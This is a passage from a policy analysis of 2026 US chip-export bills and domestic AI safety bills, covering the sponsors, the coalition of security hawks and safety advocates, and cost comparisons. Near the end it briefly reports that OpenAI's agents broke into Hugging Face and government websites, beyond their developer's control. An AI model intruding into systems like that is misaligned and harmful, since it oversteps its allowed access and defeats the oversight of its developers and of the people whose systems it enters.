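Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democratic sponsor, gave a more commercial reason. She warned that China takes American technology, "uses it, copies it, and puts us out of business". Supporters of the MATCH Act make a similar case, because American toolmakers face stricter rules on sales to China than their foreign competitors do. The Republican Pete Ricketts, quoted in a statement from Senate Democrats, complained that this "puts American companies last". Moolenaar told MeriTalk that the bill would keep chipmaking jobs in the United States and allied countries. There are therefore commercial motives on both sides of the argument, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and American toolmakers have a reason to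 want ASML held to the same rules.

Conservative groups lobbied for the bills despite White House opposition. In August, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House leaders demanding that they keep all three in the final text. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes their warning that letting adversaries buy the chips and tools would be "dangerous and shortsighted". FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, endorsed the AI Overwatch Act in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (FDD Action, 2026), citing an estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

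Safety groups joined them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supported chip controls and had also campaigned in 2025 against a federal bar on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Anthropic also wants tighter controls.

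Members of the coalition support the same measure for different reasons. The AI Overwatch Act would order the government to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan to win the AI race with China. Supporters who hope the bill will make that race less dangerous must also accept its commitment to winning.

### Who sponsors rules for American companies

The bills that would regulate American AI developers have a much narrower base.

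| Bill | Whom it would restrain | Leading sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Companies selling advanced chips to adversaries | Banks and Mast (Republicans), Warren (Democrat) |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chip factory equipment | Ricketts and Michael Baumgartner (Republicans), Andy Kim (Democrat) |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | Cotton (Republican) |
| FRONTIER Act | American frontier developers | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
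| MONITOR Act | American frontier developers | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | American frontier developers | One Republican backer |

Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4281* (2026) lists five Republicans and five Democrats as Senate sponsors of the MATCH Act. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) counts 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House. Schiff is not among the Senate sponsors of either the MATCH Act or the AI Overwatch Act, and Trahan was not one of the first House sponsors of the MATCH Act. They may still support chip controls, since members often vote for bills they did not sponsor. The difference in Republican support is more revealing, since several committee chairmen support the chip bills while the three proposals for domestic regulation have one known Republican backer between them.

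Warren comes closest to supporting both groups of bills, since she backs all three chip measures and also wants limits on AI development at home. The overlap is larger outside Congress. Amodei asked for chip controls and a domestic slowdown in the same essay, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants rules for American companies as well as limits on exports. FDD Action's reasons for supporting the AI Overwatch Act do not include restricting American developers. One is that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips, which is an argument for letting American developers grow faster.

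### An alliance with critics on every side

Safety researchers and China specialists have worked together on compute since before the first chip controls. Because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had links to a foundation worried about AI risk, critics accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to humanity's distant future, of pushing the United States into a cold war with China.

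The charge is partly fair, because some of the researchers' ideas and money helped a policy that China regards as hostile. But the military reasons stated in the 2022 rule did not depend on longtermism, and several people who were worried about AI risk criticised the rule at the time.

The alliance became more useful to both groups once Trump started approving chip sales. Republicans who wanted strict controls could no longer count on the White House and needed Democratic votes. Safety advocates had lost White House support too. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear to win regulation that suited it. He also replied "Correct" to a social media post that described the AI Overwatch Act as an assault on presidential authority.

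Other opponents tried to turn Republicans against the bill. Shortly before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days, and two posts contained the same typo. Several presented the bill as a Democratic project, although Mast is a Republican chairman and most co-sponsors were Republicans. Khawam reports that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the campaign. It had little visible effect on the committee, where only two members voted no.

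Safety advocates still disagree about the controls. Daniel Kokotajlo would enforce them properly or repeal them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would relax them for countries that joined its treaty, and Amodei wants to tighten them first. All three can accept a ban on Blackwell sales for now, because China has not agreed to inspections in exchange for chips.

### What safety rules would cost compared with chip sales

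Companies that oppose safety laws often argue that the laws would help China win. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten and one of Plan A's writers, has argued that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead far less than chip sales would. If he is right, a member of Congress who cares only about the lead should worry more about Nvidia's exports than about safety tests.

Rough figures support him. If a safety law made American developers use 2% of their compute for tests and reports, and training methods improve fourfold a year, the law would set them back about five days. On the upper estimate given earlier, 100,000 H200s could bring one Chinese developer's progress forward by about fourteen months. The same number of Blackwell B200s, which the AI Overwatch Act would ban, could bring it forward by about twenty months. Even a tenth of the H200 effect would be six weeks.

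This comparison suits laws such as SB 53, which mainly require companies to publish and report information. Getting a government licence for every new model might take months, although the developer could keep doing research while waiting. The comparison does not fit a deliberate slowdown at all. A year at half speed could use up six months of the lead, and Amodei relies on chip controls to make up for such losses. A senator persuaded by Alexander's argument has a good reason to vote for testing, but would need another reason to vote for a slowdown.

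### Three places where the motives should part

In 2022 Heramb Podar predicted that American policymakers' interest in beating China would eventually divide them from people worried about AI safety. If he was right, the two groups should disagree about limits on American developers, profitable chip sales, and agreements that give China something it wants.

#### Limits on American developers

There is already a division in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 while several of their colleagues were pushing the chip bills. The White House accord with the AI companies is only voluntary.

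The 2025 defence bill complicates this account. Trump wanted it to bar states from regulating AI, but a group of Republicans got the provision removed (The Washington Stand, *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA*, 2025). Nvidia defeated a limit on its sales in the same bill, while AI developers failed to win protection from state safety laws. Some Republicans will evidently defy the president over domestic AI rules. But leaving California free to regulate doesn't limit anyone's compute, and it is much easier for them than creating a federal regulator.

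Company lobbying is also an obstacle to domestic rules, perhaps a larger one than concern about China. In California and New York, where Democrats control the legislatures, companies weakened the safety laws by lobbying about costs and innovation. Fear of losing to China gives them a stronger argument in Washington, but they would oppose costly rules even without it.

#### Profitable chip sales

Podar's prediction has so far failed on this question. Safety advocates and lawmakers with a security motive both opposed the H200 sales, while the White House and Nvidia, which wanted the revenue, supported them. The committee voted 42 to 2 when chipmakers still hoped for a market that Khawam values at tens of billions of dollars. By December, lawmakers had less to lose by voting for the bills, because Nvidia had stopped its H200 shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

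The coalition agrees only on refusing to sell chips to China. Banks's bills protect American buyers' access to those chips, however the buyers use them.

#### A deal with China

No American government has offered China better chips in return for inspections or a limit on training, so nobody knows how the coalition would respond. The sponsors' statements suggest that many of its members would object. At the June event, Banks said he hoped the United States would "draw a red line" and "never send" American AI chips to China.

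The Blackwell ban would stop Trump from trading the chips for magnets or tariff revenue, so they would still be available for a later safety agreement. But without a waiver, a president who negotiated that agreement before mid-2028 could not deliver the chips unless Congress passed a new law. Khawam would rather extend the 30-day review to Blackwells, partly because a ban can stay in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. A review would make it easier for a president to deliver chips under an agreement, but Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale made for revenue.

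China has objected to the bills in economic terms. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes an embassy spokesman who warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. The two governments still agreed on a hotline for AI incidents after the September summit, though the proposed ban was not yet law.

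### What AI incidents have changed

Incidents in 2026 gave the two groups a shared concern. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and later got into government websites, safety advocates saw models that their developer could not control. Security officials also had reason to worry, because an agent that gets into a government computer is a threat whoever built it. The White House accord followed within days of OpenAI's disclosures about the government sites. The hotline deals with the same kind of danger. The SAFE AI Act now has a Republican backer.

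Security agencies had already begun to take very advanced AI seriously. The compromise text of the 2025 defence bill required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior leaders on artificial general intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee was to focus on the military implications, so its work could lead the Pentagon to want more safeguards or simply more capable systems.

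So far the incidents have produced agreement mainly on monitoring AI companies and warning one another, which both groups can support without deciding how fast American companies should go. Fears of Chinese espionage gave the chip bills their final push, and the bills' sponsors have not proposed treating American developers with the same urgency.

Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and a Democratic majority would make it easier to bring domestic AI bills to a vote. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto would again take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats would need many of the Republicans who supported the chip bills to vote for limits on American companies too.
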